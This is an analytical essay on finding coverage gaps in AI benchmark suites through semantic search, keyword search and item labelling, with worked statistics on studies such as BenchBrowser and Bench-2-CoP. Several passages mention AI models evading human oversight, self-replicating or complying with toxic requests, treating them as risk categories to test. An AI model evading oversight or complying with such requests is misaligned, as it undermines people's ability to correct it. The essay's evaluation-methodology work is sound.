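A team that needs evidence about its own query can read further down the list. Suppose the Go team reads its first 20 results, a random 50 of those ranked from 21 to 1,000, and a random 300 of the remainder. If the search works at all, most of the relevant items missing from the first 20 should be in the second group, where a small sample has a good chance of finding some. Webber recommends this kind of divided sampling, and here the team uses the search ranking to decide where to sample most heavily.

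### Other tools that search items

Semantic search over benchmark items predates BenchBrowser. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) pooled items from several collections, including one of text benchmarks and one of tests that use images. A user can type a concept such as "Coriolis effect" and get matching items and a ranking of models on those items.

ONEBench embeds the query as typed, using a small general-purpose model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for text. Unlike BenchBrowser, it returns only items whose cosine similarity to the query is above a cut-off of 0.3 for text and 0.7 for images. It can therefore return very few items or none, which may be a sign that the collection lacks relevant items. This depends on a well-chosen cut-off, since too high a value excludes relevant items and too low a value lets in irrelevant ones.

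The tool also combines semantic search with filters on recorded information, such as the type of question. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish tasks, such as answering questions about a text, from concepts, such as geometry. They label items by task and use semantic search to find concepts. The Go team could first restrict the search to code-writing tasks to exclude the board game. Where an item has no suitable label, the team could instead require a keyword and then sort the matches by their embeddings.

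Experts checked ONEBench's results for 40 text concepts and 50 image concepts. Mean average precision was 0.85 for text and 0.73 for images. Average precision for one query is the average of the precision at the rank of each relevant result. If the relevant results are at ranks 1, 2 and 4, it is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.92. The top result was relevant for 95% of the text concepts.

These figures are not directly comparable with BenchBrowser's, because "Coriolis effect" is a much easier query than "critical thinking" or "tips for winter gardening". It is clear whether an item concerns the Coriolis effect, and the experts agreed far more often than the BenchBrowser annotators did. Still, ONEBench's good results with a small embedding model are another reason to doubt the very low scores of bge-base and bge-large. For a narrow, well-named concept, a simple search may be enough. Average precision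 would normally count relevant items that a search missed, but Ghosh and colleagues' experts removed incorrect items from the results instead of looking through the rest of the pool, so ONEBench's recall is as uncertain as BenchBrowser's.

An earlier approach relied on formal labels. *Exploring and Analyzing Machine Commonsense Benchmarks* (2020) describes a tool that converts several benchmarks to a common format and lets users request, for example, every item of the type "logical reasoning". Such a query avoids the vagueness of embeddings because it returns exactly the items with that label, but it can't find items about Go unless someone has added a label for Go.

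Other tools apply semantic search to whole benchmarks. One-Eval can match a request to its benchmark descriptions by comparing embeddings, and Shen and colleagues set a cosine similarity of 0.5 as the cut-off for a good match. *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* (Koohestani, Bekker and colleagues, 2025) also provides a search tool for benchmarks in that field. Both tools can help a team choose a benchmark to examine, but neither shows which of that benchmark's items concern Go.

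*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a larger collection of more than 160,000 items in one format, with 10.7 million responses from 444 models. OpenEval has no semantic search of its own, but someone could embed its items for a dollar or two at the rate paid for BenchBrowser. A user who found 40 Go items there could also look up how models had answered them, without rerunning the models.

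*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) dispenses with the user's query. Its method uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. It then measures how active each concept is when the model reads a benchmark's items:

coverage of a concept = (total activity of the concept) / (average total activity over all concepts)

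A value of 1 is average for that benchmark. Concepts whose average coverage across the suite is close to zero count as missing. Unlike BenchBrowser, this can reveal gaps that nobody thought to search for. But the list contains only concepts that the autoencoder has separated, and a concept can be active because an item mentions it in passing. For example, a question about a programmer who knows Go might activate the Go concept without testing the language.

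When a search finds too little, some recent systems create new items. BenchHarness, from *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026), writes items to a user's requirements, tests a model on them and uses the model's mistakes to guide further items. *BenchMeUp* (2026) describes a system for software engineering that looks for material outside existing benchmarks, such as a code repository and a bug fix made in it. Its agents turn this material into test items and run them in a fresh environment to check that they work. BenchBrowser also has a model write items, but uses them only as search queries. Diddee and colleagues prefer to return existing items because people have already checked them, although the errors in MMLU show that such checks can fail.

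## Using search results to show gaps in a suite

A team that searches a suite for Go and finds almost nothing relevant may want to say that the suite hardly tests Go. This could mean either that the suite has too few Go items to measure how well a model writes Go, or that Go is so small a share of the programming items that the overall coding score barely reflects it, as with the 86.5% score in the first section.

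The suite needs enough Go items to measure a model's skill in Go. If a model has an even chance of solving each of n items, its score has a standard error of 0.5/√n. That is 29 percentage points for 3 items, 9 for 30 and 3 for 300, so 300 Go items would make a decent test even among 70,000 others. How much the coding score reflects skill in Go depends instead on the share of programming items that use Go. To make a claim about either, the team needs to find nearly all the relevant items or estimate how many it has missed.

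### The facet experiment

Diddee and colleagues used BenchBrowser to look for gaps in its database. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote 20 broad capabilities and six variants of each, although the published tables list four or five for some. The variants of a capability differ in one respect, such as the programming language or the destination of a trip. The researchers checked by hand that the variants used different words, so that a keyword search could in principle tell them apart.

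They ran each variant through BenchBrowser, and GPT-5 mini judged the results. The score is the share of results that it labelled relevant. Partially relevant items, which counted as successes in the earlier tests, do not count here. These are the scores for two of the capabilities:

| Write a function in… | Python | C++ | Rust | JavaScript | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.867 | 0.741 | 0.478 | 0.346 | 0.286 | 0.100 |

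| Write a story in this genre | Fantasy | Science fiction | Mystery | Romance | Horror | Historical fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.759 | 0.679 | 0.654 | 0.625 | 0.583 | 0.517 |

Diddee and colleagues conclude that some facets dominate the database while others are "nearly absent from benchmarks", and that a good programming score may mostly reflect skill in Python.

All twelve scores match fractions with a denominator of 30 or less, so BenchBrowser probably returned 30 items for each variant and then filtered some out. If so, the judge accepted 26 of 30 results for Python, 20 of 27 for C++ and 3 of 30 for Go. For stories, it accepted 22 of 29 for fantasy and 15 of 29 for historical fiction. Historical fiction doesn't look scarce if 15 of the top results are relevant, so only the programming scores look like evidence of a serious gap.

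### Why the score is not a count

The score is precision at k, with k at about 30. If a suite holds R relevant items, the highest possible score is

min(R, k) / k

Once R reaches 30, further items can't raise this limit. Below 30, a low score may mean that few items exist or that the search ranked them badly. Four invented facets illustrate the problem:

| Relevant items in the suite | Relevant items in the first 30 results | Score |
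|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 3 | 0.10 |

If the search and the judge were both perfect, a score below 1 would give the exact number of matching items in the database, so Go's score of 0.10 would mean that the database had only three Go items. But the search or the judge must have made mistakes on Python. HumanEval alone has 164 Python problems, more than enough to fill the 30 results, yet four of the results were not counted as matches. The same kinds of mistakes could have lowered the score for Go.

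The ratio between two scores also doesn't show the ratio between the numbers of items. Python's score is almost nine times Go's, but the database could hold fifty times as many Python items as Go items, or only twice as many.

Longer lists would help separate scarcity from bad ranking. If the search finds three Go items in the first 30 results and still only three in the first 1,000, scarcity becomes more likely. If it finds 40 in the first 1,000, the items exist but the search ranks them too low. Diddee and colleagues measured how precision changes with longer lists for their broader sets of use cases, but report a single score for each facet.

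### Where 20 C++ items could come from

The score for C++ is harder to explain than the one for Go. Of the 19 benchmarks that Diddee and colleagues list, only HumanEval is dedicated to code, and its problems are in Python. A separate table of scoring methods includes a few more benchmarks, such as MT-Bench and Koala, so the database may be somewhat larger than the list.

Some of the C++ results, even twenty of them, could come from benchmarks of general requests, such as AlpacaEval and InfoBench, because people ask chatbots for C++ programs. But it would be odd for these benchmarks to have more requests for Rust than for JavaScript or Java, which far more people use.

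The judge may instead have counted Python items as evidence of skill in C++. It was instructed to decide whether the skills needed for an item would "directly apply to the user's task". By that standard, the HumanEval problem about close numbers is reasonable evidence that a model can write functions in C++. Diddee and colleagues note that items on Java may be partially relevant to someone interested in Python. However, the same argument applies to Go, so a judge that counted transferable skill consistently would not have given C++ a score seven times as high as Go's.

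The results for the six languages total about 160 items. At 8.5 seconds each, one person could read them in under half an hour and count how many require the language searched for.

Other capabilities have suspicious scores too. "Debug syntax error" scored 0.867, although none of the listed benchmarks is about debugging. "Summarize as legal memo" scored 1.000, while summarising as a tweet scored 0.483. The database has over 1,500 professional law questions from MMLU, and it seems more likely that the judge accepted some of these than that every result asked for a legal memo.

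If the judge did give credit for related skills, the high scores overstate coverage, and C++ may be almost as neglected as Go. The claim that the database's programming items are mostly in Python would still be right, but the ranking of the other languages would mean little. The list of benchmarks is good evidence for the claim about Python even without a search.

### The keyword check

To check whether semantic search had caused the differences, Diddee and colleagues repeated the experiment with BM25 and accepted an item only if it contained the word that distinguishes the variant, such as "Python" or "Go". The best and worst variants of each capability again differed widely. They conclude that the gaps come from the benchmarks' contents rather than from a search that misses relevant items.

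The check shows that embeddings alone did not create the pattern. It is weaker evidence about any particular facet, because keyword search itself works badly for some facets. The 30 results of a search for "Go" can all be items that use the verb. Keyword search also misses relevant items that don't contain the search term, such as the unfinished Go function, or a request for a story set at the court of Henry VIII that never uses the words "historical fiction".

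The semantic and keyword searches also covered the same database. If the judge was too lenient on C++ or too strict on Go, changing the search method would not correct that bias.

A keyword search could have provided better evidence than another set of scores. It can list every item in the database that contains "Golang", "package main" or "in Go", and a person can read the whole list and count the items that are about Go. That count would be a firm minimum for the number of Go items in the database.

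Diddee and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion of limitations. They note that a language model chose the facets and that no person checked whether those facets matter. They intend the results to highlight differences for people to inspect, not to settle which facets need more items. The experiment is useful for that purpose because it produced 120 leads to follow up.

### Searching for a skill instead of a topic

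Embeddings are generally better at matching what a text is about than what someone needs to know or do to answer it. For example, one question might ask how many socks to take from a drawer to be sure of a pair, and another how many people must be in a room to be sure that two share a birth month. Both use the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more objects than boxes, some box must hold at least two. A search from the socks question may still rank items about laundry above the birth-month question.

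*BRIGHT*, by Su, Yen and colleagues, presents a benchmark for searches of this kind, with nearly 1,400 queries in 12 tasks. In some tasks, the query is a question from Stack Exchange and the relevant texts are web pages that people linked in their answers. In others, the query is a mathematics problem and the relevant texts are other problems that use the same theorem. Searching for these problems is much like finding benchmark items that test the same skill.

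The scores below are NDCG at 10 (the ranking measure from the section on dataset cards), on a scale of 0 to 100. They come from *Learning When to Think* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the system AURA. ReasonIR and DIVER are embedding models trained for searches that require reasoning.

| Search method | Average of 12 tasks | Problems with the same theorem | Competition mathematics | LeetCode programming problems |
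|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 14.5 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 24.4 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 17.9 | 23.5 | 8.5 | 23.6 |
| ReasonIR | 24.4 | 31.9 | 14.7 | 35.0 |
| DIVER | 28.9 | 38.4 | 10.7 | 37.6 |
| AURA | 34.7 | 43.2 | 17.0 | 40.9 |

AURA reasons about the query in short steps and updates the embedding after each one. A small separate model estimates whether the steps are still helping and stops them when they are not. This made AURA the best of the compared systems, but its score of 17.0 on competition mathematics is still poor.

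The older systems' low scores are not due to one laboratory's set-up. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) describes a rerun of eight models from the original evaluation, with results almost identical to the published ones.

Scores have nonetheless risen quickly. In July 2024, the best embedding model on Su and colleagues' leaderboard scored 22.5 with the original queries. By June 2025, the top system, which used a second stage to reorder the results, scored 40.3. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives 38.1 for the best single embedding model. It also reports that agents that search and reason in several rounds do better but need far more computation. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) gives an average of 53.36 for one such agent. That average seems to cover only four of the 12 tasks, apparently none of them about theorems, so it isn't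 comparable with the other scores.

BenchBrowser has a language model rewrite the query, but this does not reliably improve search results. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, expanding the queries with GPT-4 raised BM25's average score from 14.5 to 27.0. But on competition mathematics, it lowered BM25's score from 6.2 to 3.9 and ReasonIR's from 14.7 to 7.4. When a much smaller model rewrote the queries, the average score fell for all four search methods they tested.

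Training a model for such tasks could also increase the risk that a search for a Go function returns the same function in Python. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the query is a Python program that counts the edits needed to turn one word into another, and the relevant text is a C++ program that does the same.

A low score is therefore ambiguous, especially for an abstract skill. A search for "critical thinking" might return few good items because the suite has few, or because the wording of the good ones doesn't resemble the query. A high score is less ambiguous, since anyone can read the relevant items it found.

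### What a single embedding cannot represent

Better training may not remove every blind spot. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the number of dimensions (how many numbers each embedding contains) limits which sets of results a search can return.

Suppose a suite has n items and all embeddings have length 1. Suppose also that for every possible set of k items, some query ranks exactly those items first, with each scoring at least 2γ higher than any item outside the set. Then the number of dimensions d must satisfy

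C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k items. The proof has three steps:

1. Two queries that pick out different sets must be at least 2γ apart, or they could not both rank their own sets first by the required margin.
2. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
3. In d dimensions, the large ball has ((1 + γ)/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so it has room for at most that many queries.

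With γ at 0.1, a suite of 70,000 items needs at least 76 dimensions for sets of 20 and about 2,200 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in common research use have about 4,000 dimensions, so the bound does not rule out any list of 20 results for a tool like BenchBrowser. The bound is only a minimum, though, and Weller and colleagues found that the real requirement can be several times higher. But users don't need every possible set of 20 items, since almost all would be meaningless mixtures.

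Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short texts, each listing things that a person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?". Two texts answer each query. The embedding models struggled with this seemingly trivial task to find even 20% of the right texts within their first 100 results. BM25 was almost perfect. In a smaller version with 46 texts, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro read all the texts and answered every query correctly.

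A lack of dimensions cannot be the main reason for these failures. Twelve dimensions were enough for the 46 texts when the researchers adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the answers, yet real models with far more dimensions failed. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) argues that the number of dimensions needed for the best possible embeddings grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that on realistic benchmarks, embedding models also perform far below what their document embeddings would allow, and that the difficulty can lie in learning where to place the queries.

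Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, defend the idea that retrieval with a single embedding per text has a built-in limit. They construct queries and documents for which a single embedding would have to be exponentially large, while several per text could be of manageable size. On a benchmark based on this construction, single-embedding models did poorly and improved only slightly with training.

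A current model can miss an obvious match, and for someone looking for gaps, that matters more than the cause. Texts in LIMIT mention dozens of things, and each query is about one of them. A long programming item that mentions Go once in a page of requirements has the same form. Weller and colleagues say they cannot predict which combinations a model will fail on, so a team can't tell from its query whether the search will miss matches.

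Keyword search and embedding search fail on different items, which is a good reason to run both. When the researchers replaced the things people liked with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89%, while the score of one embedding model, Qwen3, fell by 38.9%.

### How to support a claim of absence

A team that wants to report a gap could proceed as follows:

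1. Decide what counts as a Go item before searching.
2. Write several queries. These could include the request as typed, synonyms such as "Golang", invented items in different formats, and fragments of Go code. The original wording should stay among them because rewriting sometimes makes a search worse. Diddee and colleagues kept the results of only one of five wordings for part of their human study, but to look for a gap it is better to merge the results of all of them.
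3. Run the queries through both keyword and semantic search, and pool the results. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025) reports that merging the rankings from just two versions of keyword search consistently improved recall without harming the top results.
4. Read well beyond the first 30 results and count the relevant items. The team should note the total after 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 results, because a total that is still rising means that the search has not finished.
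5. Test the search on items that are certain to be there. The team could translate 40 HumanEval problems into requests for Go, add them to the database and see how many the searches find. Planted items may be easier to find than real ones, so a good result is only mildly reassuring, but a bad one means that the search can't support a claim about gaps.
6. Read a random sample of the items that no search returned.

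Suppose the searches return 2,000 different items from a suite of 70,000, and 12 of them ask for Go code. The team then reads a random 3,000 of the other 68,000 and finds no other Go items. By the rule of three, up to about 68 could remain, so the suite has between 12 and about 80 Go items. Reading these 5,000 items would take one person about 12 hours at 8.5 seconds each.

The team can now say that Go makes up at most about 0.1% of the suite. It can't yet say that the suite is unable to measure Go, because a score based on 80 items would have a standard error of less than 6 points. To say that the suite favours Python over Go, the team would have to count the Python items in the same way. It should also name the benchmarks it searched, since a benchmark outside the database might contain many Go items.

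Showing that a suite has no Go items at all is much harder. To be 95% confident that the searches missed fewer than 10 items, the team would have to read about 17,600 of the remaining 68,000 without finding any. To rule out even one missed item, it would have to read about 64,600. Showing that a suite has no items on a topic, such as loss of control over AI, therefore requires a person or a language model to check almost every item.

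## Labelling every item in advance

Showing that a suite contains nothing on a topic requires checking almost every item. A language model can do this for many topics at once by reading each item and labelling it with the categories it tests, chosen from a list. Anyone can later filter or count these labels.

The work has four steps:

1. Choose the categories and define each one.
2. Have the model read every item and assign the categories that apply.
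3. Have people label a sample of the same items, and compare their labels with the model's.
4. Add up the labels, for example as the share of items in each category.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, used these steps to check whether popular benchmarks test for the risks that concern European regulators. Their study is a good test of the method because its most striking result is a claim that something is missing from the benchmarks.

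### The European categories

The EU's AI Act has a Code of Practice that sets out how developers of the most powerful general-purpose models should assess serious risks. Prandi and colleagues took 22 categories from it. Thirteen are capabilities, or things a model can do, such as carrying out cyberattacks or evading human oversight. The other nine are propensities, or things a model tends to do, such as discriminating or hallucinating (presenting false information as fact).

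They started with the benchmarks that five large AI developers report. They left out those on coding and mathematics, which they judged to have little to do with safety, kept five others, and added Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a newer set of very hard questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions in total.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Questions | Share labelled as testing hallucination |
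|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 115,700 | 76.6% |
| BBQ | Questions that probe social bias | 58,492 | 6.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 | 83.0% |
| BIG-bench Hard | Difficult tasks of many kinds | 6,511 | 35.8% |
| HLE | Very hard questions by experts | 2,500 | 74.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common falsehoods | 790 | 93.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, labelled every question. Its prompt contained the question, the correct answer, any answer options and a short description of each category. The model had to assign a category if the question tested it directly, if answering correctly necessarily demonstrated it, or if it was the question's main concern. A question could get several labels or none.

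For the check, five researchers labelled a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark. They first worked through 20 examples together. At least two of them independently labelled about a fifth of the sample, and the group settled disagreements by discussion. Gemini's labels matched the final ones more closely than two other models' labels, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Of Gemini's capability labels, 78% were correct, and they included 76% of those the researchers had assigned. Prandi and colleagues don't report how well the researchers agreed with one another before their discussions.

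They found that, on average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions covered hallucination and 31.2% covered unreliable performance. Across all the benchmarks, 31 questions covered cyberattacks, 17 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and five covered autonomy. None covered evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automated AI research.

### What the 61.6% counts

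The 61.6% is the plain average of the last column in the table, so TruthfulQA's 790 questions count as much as MMLU's 115,700. If every question had equal weight, the figure would be about 54%. Each percentage in that column is a share of all the questions in a benchmark, although Prandi and colleagues describe the 61.6% as a share of the questions relevant to regulation.

The meaning of the label is a bigger problem. The 22 categories don't include ordinary factual knowledge, so a history question doesn't fit naturally into any of them. The model could have left such questions unlabelled, but it put most of MMLU under hallucination, presumably because a wrong answer is a false statement. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing something with making something up. Apart from TruthfulQA, which is designed to provoke false statements, most of the questions in the category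 have a right answer that a model might not know.

The best-covered capability, processing several kinds of data such as text and images, has a similar problem. It accounts for 81% of the capability labels, but most questions with that label are pure text and only mention something visual, as when a geometry problem describes a diagram. Prandi and colleagues call this coverage misleading.

The paper accepts a strange result for HLE with less scepticism. The model labelled 1,852 of HLE's 2,500 questions as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, the same number as testing hallucination, and 1,855 as testing unreliability. The paper concludes that HLE gives harmful use a very high priority. The model seems more likely to have attached the same group of labels to most of the hard questions, whatever they were about. The sample of 597 included only 30 HLE questions, so even a serious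 error there could have had little effect on the overall kappa.

Adding up the labels makes these errors harder to see. Prandi and colleagues grouped the categories into four broad risks and calculated a "coverage" for each by adding the counts of its categories, so a question with two labels in the same group counts twice. They list 3,396 questions under CBRN risks, but 1,857 of these have the doubtful "harmful use" label and only 17 concern CBRN threats themselves. Loss of control has 844 questions, 813 of them labelled as testing misalignment with human values. Prandi and colleagues say most of those 813 are MMLU exam questions about ethical theories.

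### The training questions in MMLU

The figure of 115,700 questions for MMLU is also suspicious, because the test set has only 14,042. Prandi and colleagues almost certainly included the "auxiliary_train" set, though they don't mention it. TensorFlow's listing for *hendrycks_test*, a copy of MMLU, shows 99,842 questions in that set. Subtracting these from 115,700 leaves 15,858, which is close to the 15,908 that *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (2024) gives as the size of the whole benchmark.

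If so, 51% of the questions in the study are training material that doesn't count toward MMLU scores. The check would also be weaker, because only about 43 of the 317 MMLU questions in the sample would be from MMLU proper.

The main findings still hold. The published totals don't show what share of the real MMLU questions has the hallucination label, but the average across the six benchmarks would be between 49% and 66% whatever that share is. The zeros are even more certain, because removing questions can't add any about evading oversight.

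### How far to trust the zeros

The check on 597 questions provides almost no direct evidence about rare categories. If 31 of 194,955 questions concern cyberattacks, a random sample of 597 would contain 0.1 of them on average. The kappa for capabilities must mostly reflect agreement on the common ones, so it can't show how well the model recognises a question about evading oversight.

A zero can still be convincing, because a labeller with mediocre recall is unlikely to miss every relevant item. If there are R such items and the labeller recognises each with probability r, then

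chance of finding none = (1 − r)^R

With r at 0.76, the average recall for capabilities, the chance of missing all three of three relevant items is 1.4%. With r at only 0.5, the chance of missing all ten of ten is 0.1%. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would withstand a good deal of labelling error, which is true if the errors are random. They add that the labelling counted even indirect connections, such as the text questions that describe a diagram, so real coverage is probably lower still.

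The formula doesn't cover errors that come from the instructions, because those affect every item alike. The Code's category "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify own implementation" became "Self-modification: Altering own code or behavior" in the prompt, with no mention of copying. A model that followed the prompt exactly would leave every question about self-replication unlabelled. The category for AI research became "Automating AI research/creation", which reasonably excludes MMLU's exam questions on machine learning, but someone who wanted to know whether the benchmarks test the knowledge needed for AI research would count those questions.

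One could easily test the zeros further by searching the questions for words such as "oversight", "shut down" and "copy itself", or by planting 40 suitable items from a safety test and counting how many get the right label. I expect the result for oversight to hold, since exam questions and bias tests are unlikely to include items that test whether a model evades oversight. Such items normally have to give the model a task and a way to avoid being watched.

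The choice of benchmarks matters more than the labelling. Prandi and colleagues left out SWE-bench, in which models fix faults in real software and which is closer to AI research than any exam. They also left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test that appears in their own table of benchmarks used by OpenAI and Anthropic, without explaining why. None of the six benchmarks they included is a dedicated safety test for agents, meaning models that act on their own with tools. They acknowledge that such tests exist and mention the outside evaluators METR and Apollo, but argue that this work is often confidential and so doesn't help the public hold developers to account. Their result is good evidence that these six benchmarks don't test for loss of control, but it doesn't rule out that other benchmarks do.

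### Other ways to choose the labels

Prandi and colleagues took their categories from a regulator. Other researchers have written their own, or had a model derive them from the items:

- BenchHub, from *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), sorts items by subject, skill and cultural setting.
- Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, grade how much of each ability an item demands. Their labelled collection is called ADeLe.
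- Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, arrange a benchmark's items in a tree, from broad abilities down to narrow ones.
- Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLEVAL*, extract skills from the items and combine them with the scores of thousands of models.
- *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* uses concepts from inside a model, as the section on semantic retrieval described.

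| System | Items | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| BenchHub | 839,000 from 54 benchmarks | 87.1% accuracy for subject, on 307 items with known labels |
| ADeLe | 16,108 from 20 benchmarks | Average rank correlation of 0.86 with grades that five people agreed on |
| EvalTree | One benchmark at a time | Recovery of weaknesses planted in artificial scores |
| SkillEval | 9,523 from five benchmarks | People accepted 83.6% of 780 sampled labels |
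| Competency Gaps | Ten benchmarks in the main test | Similar results after dropping a random 20% of items |

BenchHub is the closest to a library catalogue. A small model trained for the purpose labels each item by subject (there are 64), by skill (knowledge, reasoning or values) and by whether it depends on a particular culture. The model is instructed to label what an item requires rather than what it mentions, so a problem about counting apples belongs under mathematics, not food. The labels for answer format and any need for tools come from the benchmark's description instead, so they can be wrong in the same ways as a dataset card.

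The 87.1% accuracy is lenient because a set of labels counted as correct if it included the right subject, even if the others were wrong. A person checked a harder sample of more than 200 items, each with several subjects, for both wrong and missing labels. The F1 score on this sample, which combines precision and recall, was 0.835 for the six broad subject groups and 0.754 for the 64 subjects.

BenchHub's most useful result is that 65.1% of its English items fall outside the subjects their benchmarks advertise. For example, NQ-open, a general question-answering benchmark, has questions about Indian currency. Random labelling errors don't explain this, since deliberately corrupting 30% of the labels raised the figure only to about 69%. The figure does depend on how narrowly one reads each benchmark's stated purpose. One researcher made that judgement for every benchmark and a second repeated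 it, with 91.7% agreement. Even a generous reading would probably leave many items that a search of benchmark descriptions would miss. But subject labels this broad could at best narrow the Go team's search to programming.

### Grades instead of categories

A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish an item that barely uses a skill from one that demands a lot of it. Zhou and colleagues instead have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade each item from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales, including one for reasoning about other people's minds. In a well-known puzzle, the solver must say where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. This puzzle might get a 4 on that scale and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

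Eleven of the scales are for abilities and five are for knowledge. The other two are for how unusual an item is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, an item with ten easy sums, all of which must be right, is harder than an item with one but needs no more mathematics.

The grades show that many benchmarks don't measure what their designers intended, or measure other things as well. Some lack items at certain levels of the ability they are meant to test, so they can't distinguish models at those levels. Others depend heavily on abilities they aren't meant to test. Most benchmarks in the collection have no items that require reasoning about other minds or about physical space.

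Grades also allow a more stable measure of a model. Zhou and colleagues took the 3,785 items on which no other demand was graded higher than natural science, and estimated that Llama-3.1-405B would get half the questions right at level 4.3. The model's average score on these items was 62%. Adding 500 copies of the hardest ones would reduce the average to below 40%, but the estimated level would stay at 4.3.

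The drawback is that 18 scales have to be very general to cover everything. Programming in Go, for example, would come under knowledge of formal sciences, along with statistics and logic.

### Labels derived from the items

Zeng and colleagues object that any single level of detail is too broad for some purposes and too narrow for others. EvalTree therefore builds its categories in four stages:

1. A language model describes the ability that each item requires, without mentioning the item's particular content.
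2. An embedding model embeds each description.
3. A clustering method divides the descriptions into groups, then divides each group again, and so on down to single items.
4. A language model names each group by summarising the names of the groups below it.

EvalTree's first stage resembles BenchBrowser's shorthand labels, but EvalTree also produces a hierarchy that people can browse. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the tree showed that GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those about geometric relationships that need trigonometry.

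To test the method, Zeng and colleagues invented scores for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses. EvalTree generally recovered these better than two earlier methods did. When each method had to name 20 weaknesses on MATH, the other two cost about 8 and 20 times as much as EvalTree. These tests are only indirect evidence about the labels, since a group with a misleading name can still contain the items that a model fails.

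A group's name can be misleading. In Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. EvalTree named one group of Chatbot Arena items "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts", and some weak models ranked far above GPT-4 in it. Zeng and colleagues read the items and found many toxic requests, for which voters had preferred models that complied over models that refused. Someone who saw only the name might have concluded that GPT-4 was bad at inclusive communication.

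The tree also puts each item in only one group at each level. A problem that needs both algebra and geometry has to go under one or the other, so the size of the geometry group isn't a count of all the problems that require geometry.

SkillEval allows several skills per item. GPT-4o mini listed the skills needed for each of 9,523 items, using 13,276 different phrases. A clustering method merged these into 100 skills. Another model estimated the ability of 3,811 language models at each skill from the items they had answered correctly.

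Three engineers checked a sample of the labels by judging whether each question required the skill assigned to it. They accepted 83.6% of the sample, which measures the labels' precision. They didn't look for skills that the labels had left out, so recall is unknown, and a low count for a skill could again mean either that few items test it or that the labels missed many that do. At least a third of the 100 skills had fewer than ten items each. With ten items, a model's score can have a standard error of 16 percentage points.

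Named skills made the estimates much more consistent. When Arda and colleagues retrained their system from different random starting points, its estimates of models' skills correlated at 0.96 between runs. For a rival system with unnamed dimensions, the correlation was about zero, or at most 0.43 after the researchers rotated the dimensions to match between runs. But the rival system predicted answers to new questions slightly better, because it could use all its dimensions for every item.

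### Concepts from inside a model

The Competency Gaps method checked a suite of ten benchmarks for tens of thousands of concepts from inside Llama 3.1 8B and found that 314 were missing. One was about an assistant describing what it can and can't do, and another was about complying with regulations. In SWE-bench, the method found little on compilers and computer security, which makes sense because none of the benchmark's 12 software projects is about either.

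The SWE-bench result is persuasive because someone can check it against the list of projects. The missing concepts about the assistant are harder to interpret, because the method measures activity while the model reads the benchmark's questions, and these seldom contain an assistant explaining itself. A question that should lead a model to admit its limits might therefore leave the matching concept inactive. Conversely, one of the best-covered concepts in the suite was discussion of English Premier League football, which is very unlikely to be a main target of ten benchmarks of mathematics, logic, facts and bias.

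A different model's autoencoder gave similar themes but not the same concepts, so a statement such as "this suite lacks questions about regulation" may hold across models, but the count of 314 does not.

### Clusters without preset labels

Researchers can also group the items first and name the groups afterwards. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) applies this to prompts from several safety benchmarks and reports six clusters. The study measures how distinct they are with the silhouette score, which for one item is

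silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the item's average distance from the other items in its cluster, and b is its average distance from the items in the nearest other cluster. The score approaches 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, and is about 0 when they overlap. The average was 0.472, so the groups were real but not sharply separated.

The names depended more on existing categories than the groups did. GPT-4 received four prompts from each cluster and chose a name from an existing list of harms, such as "Criminal Planning" or "Suicide and Self Harm". It was instructed to answer "Other" if nothing fitted, but it never did. Either the list covered every cluster or GPT-4 tended to choose a listed harm even when none fitted, and four prompts per cluster aren't enough to tell which.

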